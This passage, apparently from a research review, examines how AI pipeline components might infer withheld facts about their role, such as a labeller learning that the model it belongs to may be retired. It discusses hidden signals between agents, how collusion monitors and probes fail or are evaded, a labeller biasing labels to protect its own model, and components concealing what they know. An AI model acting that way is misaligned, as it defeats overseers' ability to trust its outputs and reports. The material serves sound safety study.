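The first term is at most εₙ. The second term is at most what the previous output reveals about the earlier secrets, by the data-processing inequality and because the last secret is independent of everything earlier. Repeating this for each agent gives an upper bound of ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ. If every agent has the same limit ε, five agents can leak at most 5ε. The bound grows only in proportion to the length of the chain, and an agent's position does not affect how much its limit adds.

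Both versions of the proof also require an agent's public inputs to be unrelated to what earlier agents received, a condition the theorem does not state. Suppose the first two agents both receive R as a public input. The first outputs S₁ XOR R, and the second uses R to recover S₁ and outputs it. Neither output reveals anything about its own agent's secret, so both checks show zero leakage and both bounds are zero, even though the final output is the first agent's secret.

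Components in real pipelines often share files, and copies of one model share everything they learned in training. If this shared information is relevant to the secret, checking each component separately does not guarantee any limit on what the chain can leak.

### Training agents to leak less

Asif and Amiri also propose a remedy. During training, they penalize agents for wrong answers and for mutual information between each agent's output and its secret. Nobody can calculate this mutual information directly for a large language model, so they estimate it with a small network that learns to distinguish real pairs of outputs and secrets from shuffled ones. If the network can't tell them apart, the outputs probably carry little information about the secrets.

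The experiments used chains of two to five small models on medical questions, financial questions and a privacy benchmark. In the medical and financial tests, the secrets included private prompts and internal routing states. These are facts about the pipeline itself, so they are closer to situational facts than a patient's diagnosis is. But the experiments tested whether an adversary could infer an agent's secret from its output, not whether another agent learned about its own situation.

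The results for a model with 7 billion parameters on the medical questions are typical:

| Agents | Training | Estimated leakage per agent | Adversary failed to infer the secret | Harmless tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.49 | 42% | 95% |
| 2 | With penalty | 0.06 | 81% | 89% |
| 5 | Ordinary | 1.05 | 21% | 87% |
| 5 | With penalty | 0.14 | 70% | 81% |

The penalty greatly reduced leakage but lowered harmless success by six percentage points. The drop ranged from four to eight points across all the models and tasks. With five agents, the adversary still inferred the secret in 30% of cases.

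The high success rates need independent confirmation. For the two-agent chain with ordinary training, Asif and Amiri report an average prediction error that corresponds to a typical probability of about 27% for the correct answer. This is hard to reconcile with 95% of answers being correct.

Asif and Amiri interpret the rise in leakage from 0.49 to 1.05 as support for their theorem. But these figures are averages of how much each agent revealed about its own secret, whereas the theorem concerns how much the final output reveals about all the agents' secrets. Leakage also grew almost linearly rather than exponentially, averaging 0.49, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.05 for chains of two, three, four and five agents. Longer chains did leak more per agent in this experiment, even though the fourth agent's job was to rewrite messages to protect privacy.

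### From personal data to situational facts

Patil et al. and Qiao et al. measured leakage of private data, not situational facts. The same mathematics applies to both, but situational facts differ from private data in ways that could make them easier or harder to reconstruct.

The most important difference is how much a component already knows. A model is unlikely to have learned anything in training about a fictional customer's blood pressure monitor, so it needs all the fragments. But it has probably learned that laboratories compare models and replace old ones. Patil and colleagues model such background knowledge by giving the adversary some information before it asks any questions.

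Background knowledge can make a fragment much more revealing. Suppose the current model's future is at stake only if it is one of the two models being compared and the laboratory will retire the loser. If the labeller gives each condition an independent 50% chance, the probability that both are true is 25%. Learning that the current model is in the comparison raises it to 50%. But if training has made the labeller 90% sure that laboratories retire the loser, the same fragment raises the probability from 45% to 90%. On average, learning whether the current model is in the comparison provides 0.31 bits of information about whether its future is at stake in the first case and 0.76 bits in the second.

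Situational facts also tend to stay the same throughout a job. Every transcript the labeller sees comes from the same comparison, so clues about that comparison can accumulate. Medical histories, by contrast, differ between customers, so a fragment about one customer usually reveals little about another.

The scoring in these experiments may also understate the danger. Patil and colleagues counted an inference as successful only if the adversary reached the specific conclusion, but a suspicion could be enough for the labeller to act on.

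Other differences favour the designer. The adversary in Patil and colleagues' experiment was trying to find a secret, while the labeller is only trying to mark transcripts. To work out its own situation, the labeller must also realize that the facts apply to itself, a step that an agent drawing conclusions about John doesn't need.

Patil and colleagues' defences would be hard to use for situational facts, because the defenders need to know which combinations to prevent. Giving the labeller that list would reveal the withheld fact. Voting would add another risk, since every voter sees the other defenders' questions and answers and could combine the fragments itself. The laboratory would therefore have to give the list and the shared records to a program or model outside the group it wants to keep uninformed.

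## Can components pass facts by hidden signals, and can that be detected?

A component might also pass on a withheld fact through a hidden signal, which is information carried in an ordinary-looking message so that a monitor does not notice it. In ordinary leakage, by contrast, anyone who reads the message and knows enough can find the fact. For example, a paraphrase may get past a search for model names, but an engineer will still understand it.

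Most research on hidden signals is about collusion, in which several agents coordinate on something their operator has not approved. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), Motwani and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can hide information in natural-sounding text. Rippin and colleagues showed in 2026 that models can do this securely. Detection experiments have tested whether agents collude or pass on task information, not whether they tell one another about their situation.

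### What a hidden signal needs

The sender can hide a signal only when several outputs would do its job equally well. The labeller has no such choice when an answer is clearly correct, because only one label is right. It has some choice on a borderline transcript, and much more if it also writes a comment.

A choice works as a hidden signal only if the receiver knows what it means and the monitor does not. The sender and receiver therefore need to share something the monitor lacks, such as private instructions, earlier messages or the same training. Copies of one model share all their weights, so they might interpret an unusual choice in the same way without agreeing on its meaning beforehand. A monitor that is another copy could interpret it too, but might share whatever goal led the sender to hide the signal.

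The sender also needs a goal that the signal serves, or training that rewarded sending it, though the developers don't have to intend either. Rose and colleagues cite work by Mathew and colleagues (2024) in which simple hidden signals emerged because training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Rewording the messages did not always remove the signals.

A strict limit on message length does little to prevent such signals. One bit is enough to convey whether "this is a test" is true, and a component can send one bit by choosing between two equally acceptable outputs. But this works only if the receiver already has the question in mind. A labeller that has never considered whether its job is a comparison would need a longer message, while copies that learned about safety tests in training probably would not.

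### When messages alone cannot reveal a signal

A hidden signal is undetectable if messages with the signal have nearly the same distribution as messages without it. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, uses this definition to work out the most that any monitor could achieve by observing agents from outside. Let D be the relative entropy between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ that is zero when they are identical. If a monitor raises a false alarm on a share α of honest cases, then

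share of signals caught ≤ α + √(D/2)

In the proof, a monitor divides everything it could observe into cases that trigger an alarm and cases that don't. The signal can raise the probability of an alarm by no more than the largest amount by which it changes the probability of any set of cases. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that amount to √(D/2).

In this formula, D is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If D is 0.005 nats and the monitor accepts false alarms in 1% of honest cases, it can catch at most 6% of signals. A more intelligent monitor with the same observations could not exceed this limit.

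The sender's advantage shrinks if it keeps signalling. Over 100 independent messages, each with a D of 0.005, D totals 0.5 nats and the limit rises to 51%. This helps little when the fact is a single bit, because the sender needs to send it only once.

For a monitor that sees only some of the messages, Ghanem multiplies D by the fraction it sees. This is correct if each message provides independent evidence. When messages are positively correlated, the formula can understate what the monitor learns, although Ghanem claims that it overstates it. For example, if every message contains the same telltale phrase, the monitor learns as much from a quarter of the messages as from all of them.

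### Traits that pass through training data

Models can also pass traits to one another through data that seem unrelated to those traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments on this effect, called subliminal learning, by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats, in the same enthusiastic tone as the teacher.

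Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small Gemma model. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student share a base model, meaning they had the same weights before fine-tuning. This is plausibly because the trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student with the same starting weights associates those changes with the same trait.

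The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights fixed. If that is right, other training methods may not produce the effect. This is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't give details of how its service fine-tunes them.

Subliminal learning is a greater concern for training than for live messages. The student changed because training on the teacher's data adjusted its weights, but reading a message doesn't change a labeller's weights. The experiments also transferred a preference, not knowledge of a particular fact. However, if this labeller favours the current model and the laboratory fine-tunes its next labeller on this one's labels, the next one could inherit the bias even though the labels look ordinary. This is more likely if both labellers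 are copies of one model, because they share a base.

### Can a designer prevent collusion?

Drexler thinks so, even for systems far more capable than people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the argument from his 2019 report, which lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The laboratory's comparison meets only some of them.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | In the laboratory's comparison |
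|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | One biased labeller may be enough |
| A partial group can succeed | One defector spoils the plan | True only if several labellers mark each transcript |
| Similar participants | Different histories and opposed objectives | All four components are copies |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | An ordinary program carries all messages |
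| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can hardly observe | True if each transcript goes to a fresh copy |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | No shared knowledge of them | Scoping withholds details, but training supplies general facts |

Drexler argues that designers have practical reasons to prefer the harder conditions anyway. Using different systems to propose and criticize answers improves the answers, and any one critic could expose a deception. Fixed models that start each problem without memory of the last give more stable results. He also counts scoping among these ordinary practices.

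Critics reply that he underestimates what very capable systems could do. Twenty systems that would each gain more by cooperating than by exposing one another might cooperate without communicating, because each could predict that the others would reason the same way. Giving the systems opposing goals would remove this incentive, but critics doubt that current training methods can set goals so precisely. They also object that systems built to catch one another's lies have to think about deception and other minds. They would prefer a system that thinks only about its technical task, with an alarm that goes off if it starts reasoning about people or other AI systems.

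That last objection matters for scoping because an auditor has to know much of what the designer wants to withhold, just as the defenders needed a list of sensitive combinations. The auditor's questions could then reveal those facts to the labeller.

Drexler answers that a general appeal to intelligence is not enough to dismiss a promising method. He also repeats his view that a highly capable system need not be an agent with its own goals. Some critics accept that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubt that such systems would be useful enough. Drexler expects them to be very good at bounded tasks such as engineering design. The disagreement is partly about what future systems will be like, which experiments on current models cannot settle. But Drexler's conditions count against using four copies of the same model, so the laboratory's pipeline is a poor example of his design even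 if he is right.

### Auditing what agents do

One can at least test whether current models collude when they have the opportunity. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, gave groups of agents cooperative tasks, such as assigning software jobs or arranging hospital transfers. The agents discussed the task and then each made its own choices. Because a formula scores every possible combination of choices, the researchers could calculate regret, which is how far the group's score falls below the score from normal cooperation:

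regret = normal score − score with the suspected group's choices

Nakamura and colleagues call the suspected group collusive if the regret reaches a chosen threshold. They also had a language model judge whether the agents' conversations showed collusion.

In their main test, the researchers gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to collude, and most of the nineteen models still showed some tendency to do so. But in the message they publish to illustrate this, one agent only claims a task and suggests that the other avoid duplicating it. Some of what they count as unprompted collusion may therefore be ordinary coordination that happened to lower the group's score. They also found agents that planned to collude and then often chose harmless actions, so judging agents by their conversations can give a different result from judging them by their actions.

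Regret measures the damage from collusion, so it doesn't show whether a fact has reached a component. If the labeller learns from a hidden signal that it is helping to choose its own replacement and still marks every transcript honestly, the regret is zero. The method also needs a correct result for comparison, which the laboratory doesn't have, because it is running the test to find out which model is better.

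Ghanem's proposed detector uses mutual information to check, across many runs, whether outcomes depend on what agents wrote more than they should. It also checks whether the pattern disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled. It combines these results with signs of unusual wording, timing and tool use into one score. The alarm threshold is set using honest runs, so that the false-alarm rate stays near 1% or 0.1%.

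Ghanem plans to test the detector against an adversary that keeps changing its signal in response, which is harder than detecting a known signal. But the paper has no detection results yet, and Ghanem labels all the figures in its results tables as placeholders until someone runs the experiments.

Dependence is also hard to interpret when the components are copies. Suppose two labellers each favour the current model on 55% of borderline transcripts. If their choices were unrelated, both would favour it on about 30%. A figure of 45% would show dependence but would not prove a hidden signal, because two copies reading the same transcript will often make the same mistake. To find out whether messages are responsible, the laboratory would have to compare the 45% with the figure for copies that cannot exchange messages.

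### Looking inside the models

Ghanem's limit applies to monitors that see only agents' outward behaviour. A developer that runs the models itself can also read their internal numbers, called activations. Rose and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize collusion from activations and tested them on a new benchmark, NARCBench.

The 50 training scenarios covered 17 fields, including medicine, law and finance. In each, four agents discussed a case and voted between two options. The researchers ran each scenario once with honest agents and once after two of the four had agreed in a private channel to push the worse option. The probe scored each agent on how much its activations resembled a colluder's.

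Rose and colleagues then tried several ways to detect collusion across the group of agents. One used only the highest of the agents' scores. Another subtracted the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which suits a group with exactly two colluders. A third measured how similar the agents' activations were to one another, without using the scores.

They tested the probes on two kinds of unfamiliar task without further training. The first included sabotaged code reviews, manipulated share prices and slanted news. The second was blackjack with hidden signals, where one player tracked the cards and told a partner about them through ordinary-looking table talk. The blackjack test is the closest of these experiments to a component secretly passing on a withheld fact.

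On blackjack, the best detection method for each of four open models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, where guessing gives 0.5. Language models that read only the conversations could not tell colluding games from honest ones without examples. Even with examples, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games. Results on the other unfamiliar tasks were much weaker. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best method caught 38% of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

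The blackjack results are weaker than they look. The best detection method varied with the model and the task, so someone monitoring a new pipeline would not know which to choose. The test also included only 20 honest games, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate. A monitor that wrongly flagged 14% of honest games would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20.

### What the probes had learned

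Every colluder in NARCBench had received instructions to collude, and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (*What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, 2026) suspected that the probes detected the instructions rather than the collusion. To test this, they ran 2,500 committee discussions, nearly all based on the same 50 scenarios, with Qwen3-14B playing the agents. Some agents received the colluders' instructions plus a note saying that the agent had decided to refuse.

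Mohsin and Rahman compared three probes. The first followed NARCBench's method, and the second also used agents that refused to join as honest examples in training. For the third, they gave agents identical prompts, let each agent decide whether to join, and trained the probe to distinguish those that joined from those that refused.

| Test | NARCBench method | Trained with refusers | Trained on free decisions |
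|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders or refusers? (AUROC) | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Same test, instructions removed (AUROC) | – | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, 1% false alarms | 6% | 86% | 19% |

The NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from agents that had refused to collude. Training with refusers seemed to solve the problem, but most of the difference between the two groups disappeared when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from the context and measured the activations again. The difference shrank less with the third probe, so activations contain some information about an agent's decision. Adding more kinds of honest behaviour to that probe's training raised its detection rate from 19% to 45%.

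Even with a 45% detection rate, the probe would produce mostly false alarms if collusion were rare. If 100 out of 100,000 groups colluded, the probe would catch 45 of them and wrongly flag 999 honest groups, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

They also found that timing can inflate a monitor's results. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990 after the committee votes, but detects nothing before then. Text monitors have a different problem. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote. A classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts.

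Mohsin and Rahman consider a probe flawed if it responds to instructions whether or not the agent follows them. A designer who relies on scoping may still find such a probe useful, because the designer wants to know whether information has reached a component, regardless of what the component does with it. Mohsin and Rahman also suggest using these probes where a monitor cannot see the instructions. But they trained theirs on instructions to collude, and a situational fact that arrived in a hidden signal might leave a much fainter trace.

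Probes also lose accuracy when conditions change. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code reviews, it still ranked colluding groups well above honest ones, but a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate produced rates of 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. In another test, they gave some agents the goal of colluding through training rather than instructions. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but its old threshold also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest runs. The probe trained on free decisions raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding runs.

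Collusion that nobody asked for is even harder to detect. Rose and colleagues ran a task from Shi and colleagues (2026) in which two agents approve or reject each other's work but cannot send enough text to check it properly. They counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Their five detection methods had AUROC scores of 0.49 to 0.73, and only two of the 229 rounds contained an explanation that mentioned collusion. They acknowledge that some of the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded. On episodes that Shi and colleagues released, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. The two detection studies used different runs and different parts of the text, so their results do not directly conflict.

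Agents can be harder to catch when they know about the monitor. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiment, a probe with a fixed threshold caught 87% of attempts when the agents did not know about it. This fell to 71% when the researchers told the agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal activity, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. A laboratory that uses probes therefore also has a reason to keep its components from knowing that the probes exist.

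## How can one test whether a component has worked out its role?

The laboratory cannot use a collusion detector to find out whether its labeller knows what the labels are for, because a component can work out its role without colluding with anyone. No published benchmark appears to measure role reconstruction directly, so a designer would have to build a separate test, but could reuse parts of several existing ones.

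### What existing tests measure

The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD; Laine and colleagues, 2024) asks models about themselves and their circumstances. In one part, the model has to tell whether each of 400 items comes from testing or from real use. Researchers still reuse these items, which have a serious weakness. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, points out that the test items are artificial multiple-choice questions while the others are real requests, so a model can largely tell them apart by appearance alone. The results also depend on wording. When Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, replaced the items with neutral paraphrases, 13 of 36 open models did significantly worse.

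*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts three SAD tasks for a much larger benchmark of 14,381 questions. In one, the model chooses which of two plans it could carry out, such as replying thoughtfully to someone's messages or relying on its charm and beauty. In another, it picks the text it is more likely to have written. In the third, it judges whether its answer to a given text would be used to evaluate its abilities. This was the only kind of task on which the median of 18 models beat all three groups of human volunteers. But the benchmark's overall score for "situational awareness" is a weak measure of situational knowledge, because it also includes causal reasoning, planning and recognizing misuse.

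Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, used two tasks of this kind. In one, the model must recognize which stage of its life cycle it is in. In the other, it must identify monitoring scripts. The second task is closer to testing for what a designer wants to withhold, because it concerns the overseers. *The Reasoning Trap* proposes a "Mirror Test" for situational awareness that a model reaches through reasoning.

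*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi et al., 2025) found that models could reliably recognize other models from their own family, and from some prominent families such as GPT and Claude, by their reasoning, writing and preferences. If the labeller recognized its own family, it would learn part of the withheld fact, but not the purpose of the comparison. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) measures whether a model in charge of other agents weighs, verifies and relays their reports as its role demands, but the model's instructions can tell it what that role is.

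*DecArena* (2026) is the most suitable setting for this test. Each agent knows only its own tools, its immediate neighbours and the messages it has received, and only the first agent receives the complete task. The benchmark measures how well the agents collaborate, but researchers could also use it for a simple test of whether the agents have worked out their roles, by stopping a run and asking each one what the whole task is.

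### Building the test

The designer begins by listing the withheld facts. Sun and colleagues' answer keys show one way to do this, since a role should not have any information in the pipeline that it does not need. The designer can then pick out the situational facts. For the labeller, these would include the facts that a comparison is under way, that the loser may be retired, that the labeller is a copy of one of the two models, and that engineers will check certain transcripts by hand.

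Each fact needs a question with a known answer, and the answer has to vary. If the labels were always for a comparison with the successor, a model that gave that answer every time would score 100% without knowing anything. Suppose instead that the laboratory uses the same labelling job in four pipelines:

- one compares the current model with its successor;
- one produces training data for a cheaper labeller;
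- one tries out a new marking scheme;
- one looks for faulty problems.

It runs each pipeline 50 times with a fresh labeller. At the end of each run, it asks the labeller what its labels are for and offers these four answers, in random order because models can favour an option based on its position.

The laboratory then repeats all 200 runs as a control, with the same model, transcripts and marking scheme, but without the clues that link the model to the rest of the pipeline. A folder called "successor-comparison" becomes "job-0417", and a log entry about the report becomes an unrelated entry of the same length. Length and layout should stay the same so that they cannot explain a difference in the answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used a similar approach for its probes, with 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task and matched in style, length and topic, but differed in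 whether the wording suggested a test or real use.

Comparing the control with an exact repeat of itself is also useful, because any difference must be noise. Nayan and colleagues did this with harmless requests and found that models' compliance rates differed between the two runs by 0.14 percentage points on average.

Even with careful matching, the control is limited because its designer can remove only the clues they recognize. If the designer leaves in a timestamp that seems harmless but helps the labeller work out its role, the timestamp will raise the scores on both versions. The comparison would then understate how much the labeller had learned from the pipeline.

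### Working out the numbers

Suppose the labeller answers correctly in 80 of the 200 control runs and 140 of the 200 pipeline runs, or 40% and 70%. The gain is 30 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gain would vary if the laboratory repeated the whole experiment, is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.047

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. That is 9.3 points, so the interval runs from about 21 to 39 points.

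Each answer is correct in a quarter of the runs, so a labeller with no information about which pipeline it was in would average 25% however it guessed. The control scored 40%, which means that the task itself provides some information. For example, the labeller may have noticed that every problem appears twice, which suggests a comparison. Only the 30 points between the control's 40% and the full pipeline's 70% come from the labeller's connections with the rest of the pipeline. Without the control, the designer might have compared 70% with 25% and concluded that the pipeline had added 45 points.

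A gain of 30 points may also mean that the labeller worked out its role in more than 30% of the runs. Suppose it learned its role from the linking clues in a share x of the pipeline runs, and did as well as the control in the others. Then

x + 0.40 × (1 − x) = 0.70

and x is 0.5. The labeller would have worked out its role in half of the runs, but it would have given the right answer in many of those anyway.

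The interval is correct only if the runs are independent. If the laboratory saved money by taking 20 answers from each of ten runs, answers from the same run would share clues and tend to be right or wrong together. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the standard error would be about 2.2 times as large, and the interval would widen to about 10 to 50 points.

Showing that nothing has leaked takes far more runs than showing that something has. If the labeller scored exactly 40% in both conditions, with 200 runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be plus or minus 9.6 points. The true gain could therefore be nearly ten points, which might be enough to matter over thousands of transcripts. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus two points would require about 4,600 runs in each condition.

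### Counting partial knowledge

Counting right answers misses suspicions. Suppose the labels are for the comparison, and the labeller gives these probabilities:

| Possible use of the labels | Control | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the successor (correct) | 20% | 38% |
| Training data | 40% | 40% |
| New marking scheme | 20% | 11% |
| Faulty problems | 20% | 11% |

The labeller's best guess is "training data" both times, so counting right answers shows no difference, even though the probability of the correct answer has almost doubled. The laboratory might well care about that increase. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) reports an argument by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that even a partial, implicit inference about a model's context can change its decisions.

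The logarithmic score measures such changes. It is the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, averaged over all runs. Here the gain is log₂(0.38/0.20), or about 0.93 bits. A gain in a single run could be luck, but the average gain over many runs should be close to zero if the labeller learns nothing from the linking clues. For an ideal reasoner, the average gain equals the mutual information between the role and the linking clues, given what the control already has. With four equally likely roles, this gain cannot exceed two bits.

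The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so if the labeller gives even one correct answer a probability of zero, the average becomes negative infinity. The Brier score avoids this by adding up the squared differences between the probability given to each answer and its true value, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and in the example the score improves from 0.88 to 0.57. Under both rules, a component gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually believes.

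The laboratory can ask the labeller for these probabilities or ask the same question many times and count the answers. Stated probabilities may be too confident, which is why *AwarenessBench* also measures calibration, using difficult science and general knowledge questions. It groups a model's answers by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct. But good calibration does not show that a labeller has worked out its role, because one that gave every role 25% would be perfectly calibrated.

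### Three kinds of evidence

The laboratory can ask the labeller what it knows, test whether its behaviour changes when the withheld fact changes, or train a probe to detect the fact in its activations. Each method can produce false positives and false negatives.

| Evidence | Main false positive | Main false negative | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | The question supplies the answer | The component conceals what it knows | Ask an open question first, and look for scores below the control |
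| Changes in behaviour | The new wording affects behaviour for another reason | The component knows the fact but does not act on it | Make a similar change to an irrelevant fact |
| Probes | The probe responds to format or wording | The component holds the fact in a form that the probe misses | Train and test the probe on different kinds of clue |

### What the component says

A multiple-choice question about the withheld fact has to include that fact among its options. A labeller that has never considered a comparison with its successor might recognize its situation on reading that option. The control reads the same options but lacks the clues needed to recognize the right one, so comparing the two does not remove this problem. The laboratory can ask one copy of the labeller an open question, such as "What do you think happens to your labels?", and give another copy the four options. The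 first copy's answer shows what the labeller has worked out unaided, while the second's shows what it could work out with a hint.

A labeller that conceals what it knows can deliberately choose wrong answers, but if it does so too often, it will score noticeably below the control. If it scored 20% in the pipeline and 40% in the control, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −29 to −11 points. A labeller can only avoid the right answer this consistently if it has information about which one is right. Questions alone would not expose a labeller that hid its knowledge by answering just as the control does.

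A model may answer honestly about itself without drawing on self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with nine sets of behaviour, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. Models saw the exact test questions and predicted their own behaviour. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the question was about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28, so the models were apparently using general knowledge about AI assistants rather than self-knowledge. They also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about agents in general, by 9 to 15 percentage points depending on the version of the question.

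Adapting their method, the laboratory could also describe the same inputs to the labeller and ask what a component that receives them is probably for. If the labeller answers correctly about this component but not about itself, it may have failed to connect the facts with its own position, like the amnesiac reading about Brad Pitt, or it may be unwilling to admit the connection. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting either.

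Models show more self-knowledge in studies that test whether they can describe their own trained behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. A model trained on examples of insecure code could then state, "The code I write is insecure." *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that the smallest possible set of added LoRA weights was enough to produce this ability. But the internal representations behind it were specific to one domain, so a model that can describe one trained habit may not be able to describe others.

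Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained versions of GPT-4.1 on data that made them broadly harmful and then on data that reversed the change. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first round of training than before it or after the second. This suggests that a model can sometimes notice changes in itself that nobody has told it about. However, a model trained to give bad answers might rate every AI system as harmful, not just itself. Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general could help to rule this out.

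These results are compatible, because Betley and colleagues asked about a narrow habit they had just trained into the model, while Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked about ordinary tendencies across many situations. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to predict it, but only narrowly, and the training also changed that behaviour. All of these studies concern behaviour stored in a model's weights. The labeller learns about its role in a particular pipeline from its context, so none of them shows how well it could report that role.

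### Whether behaviour depends on the fact

A component that lies about what it knows may still act on that knowledge. The laboratory can test for this by running two versions of the pipeline that differ only in the withheld fact. In one version, the laboratory will retire the model that loses the comparison, and in the other, it will keep both models in service whatever the result. The labeller marks the same borderline transcripts in both versions. If it favours the current model more often when the loser will be retired, it has probably received some evidence of what will happen to the loser.

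A small bias is hard to detect. Suppose the labeller favours the current model on 50% of borderline transcripts when nothing is at stake and on 55% when retirement is at stake. The laboratory would need about 1,560 borderline transcripts in each condition to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. It may not have that many, and a five-point bias could still decide a close comparison.

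A component's behaviour may also change for reasons unrelated to what the designer is testing. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, sometimes adding that the situation was real and sometimes that a grader would assess the response. On average, compliance fell by 5.8 percentage points when models were told the situation was real and by 4.8 when they were told about the grader. Since two different statements had almost the same effect, one cannot tell from a fall in compliance whether a model believes it is being tested. The laboratory could check for such effects by changing an irrelevant fact in the same way, for instance whether it will retire an old server. If that changes the labels too, the labeller may be responding only to the word "retire".

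An unchanged result is weak evidence that the labeller doesn't know the fact. The labeller may know it without this affecting its labels, or may act on it only when it expects nobody to check. A crude measure can also hide a real change. Nayan and colleagues found a significant effect in only one of 140 combinations of model and wording when they classified the responses by searching for key words, but in 21 when a language model judged the same responses.

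### What a probe can find

A probe reads a component's activations, so its result does not depend on what the component says or does. In one of Nayan and colleagues' experiments, rewording the SAD items reduced a Gemma model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on the original wording still separated the two kinds of item almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

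It is less clear what the probe had detected. It may have been format, since even a reworded multiple-choice question can look very different from a user's request. The collusion probes had a similar problem because they detected instructions to collude even in agents that refused. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, measured the effect of format in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The study independently varied whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from real use and whether it looked like a benchmark question or casual writing. An ordinary probe was trained on benchmark questions and casual user requests.

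| Prompt | Ordinary probe: classified as evaluation | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ordinary probe was wrong about nearly every prompt with an unfamiliar combination. Training on all four combinations largely solved the problem. However, Devbunova drew the training and test prompts from the same datasets, so the improved probe may have learned to recognize those datasets rather than evaluations in general.

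Noël found that the wording used to build a probe can matter more than the model. The study kept the tasks the same and combined six ways of suggesting a test with six ways of suggesting real use, giving 36 versions. Across four small Qwen models, the score rose steeply with model size in one version (correlation +0.94) and fell in another (−0.82). Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Adding more test items hardly improved reliability, but using more wordings did. The laboratory should probably vary the wording of its questions about role as well, since an interval based on 200 runs of one wording does not include this source of error.

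The laboratory could build a probe for role by using the same transcripts in all four pipelines and varying where the clues appear. If a probe trained on folder names also works when the only clues are in log entries, it is probably detecting the role rather than particular words. If it fails, the labeller may still represent its role in a form that the probe misses.

The three kinds of evidence may disagree. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models, including the models' judgments, the effects of wording on their behaviour, and probe results. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. The models that were best at recognizing tests were the least affected by changes in how a harmful request was presented. Some of the other correlations may be low because the measures are noisy, but combining the measures into one score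 would hide the disagreement. If the labeller denies knowing its role while a well-tested probe detects that knowledge, averaging the two results would understate the laboratory's reason to worry.

### Testing the joined system

A designer who tests each component before connecting it to the others has to write sample inputs, which will probably leave out the accidental clues that arise when the pipeline runs, such as a revealing error message or an explanation in inherited context. Separate tests can also miss a fact when two components each hold half of it. In the coin-toss example, both components would pass, yet connecting them could give one of them the answer.

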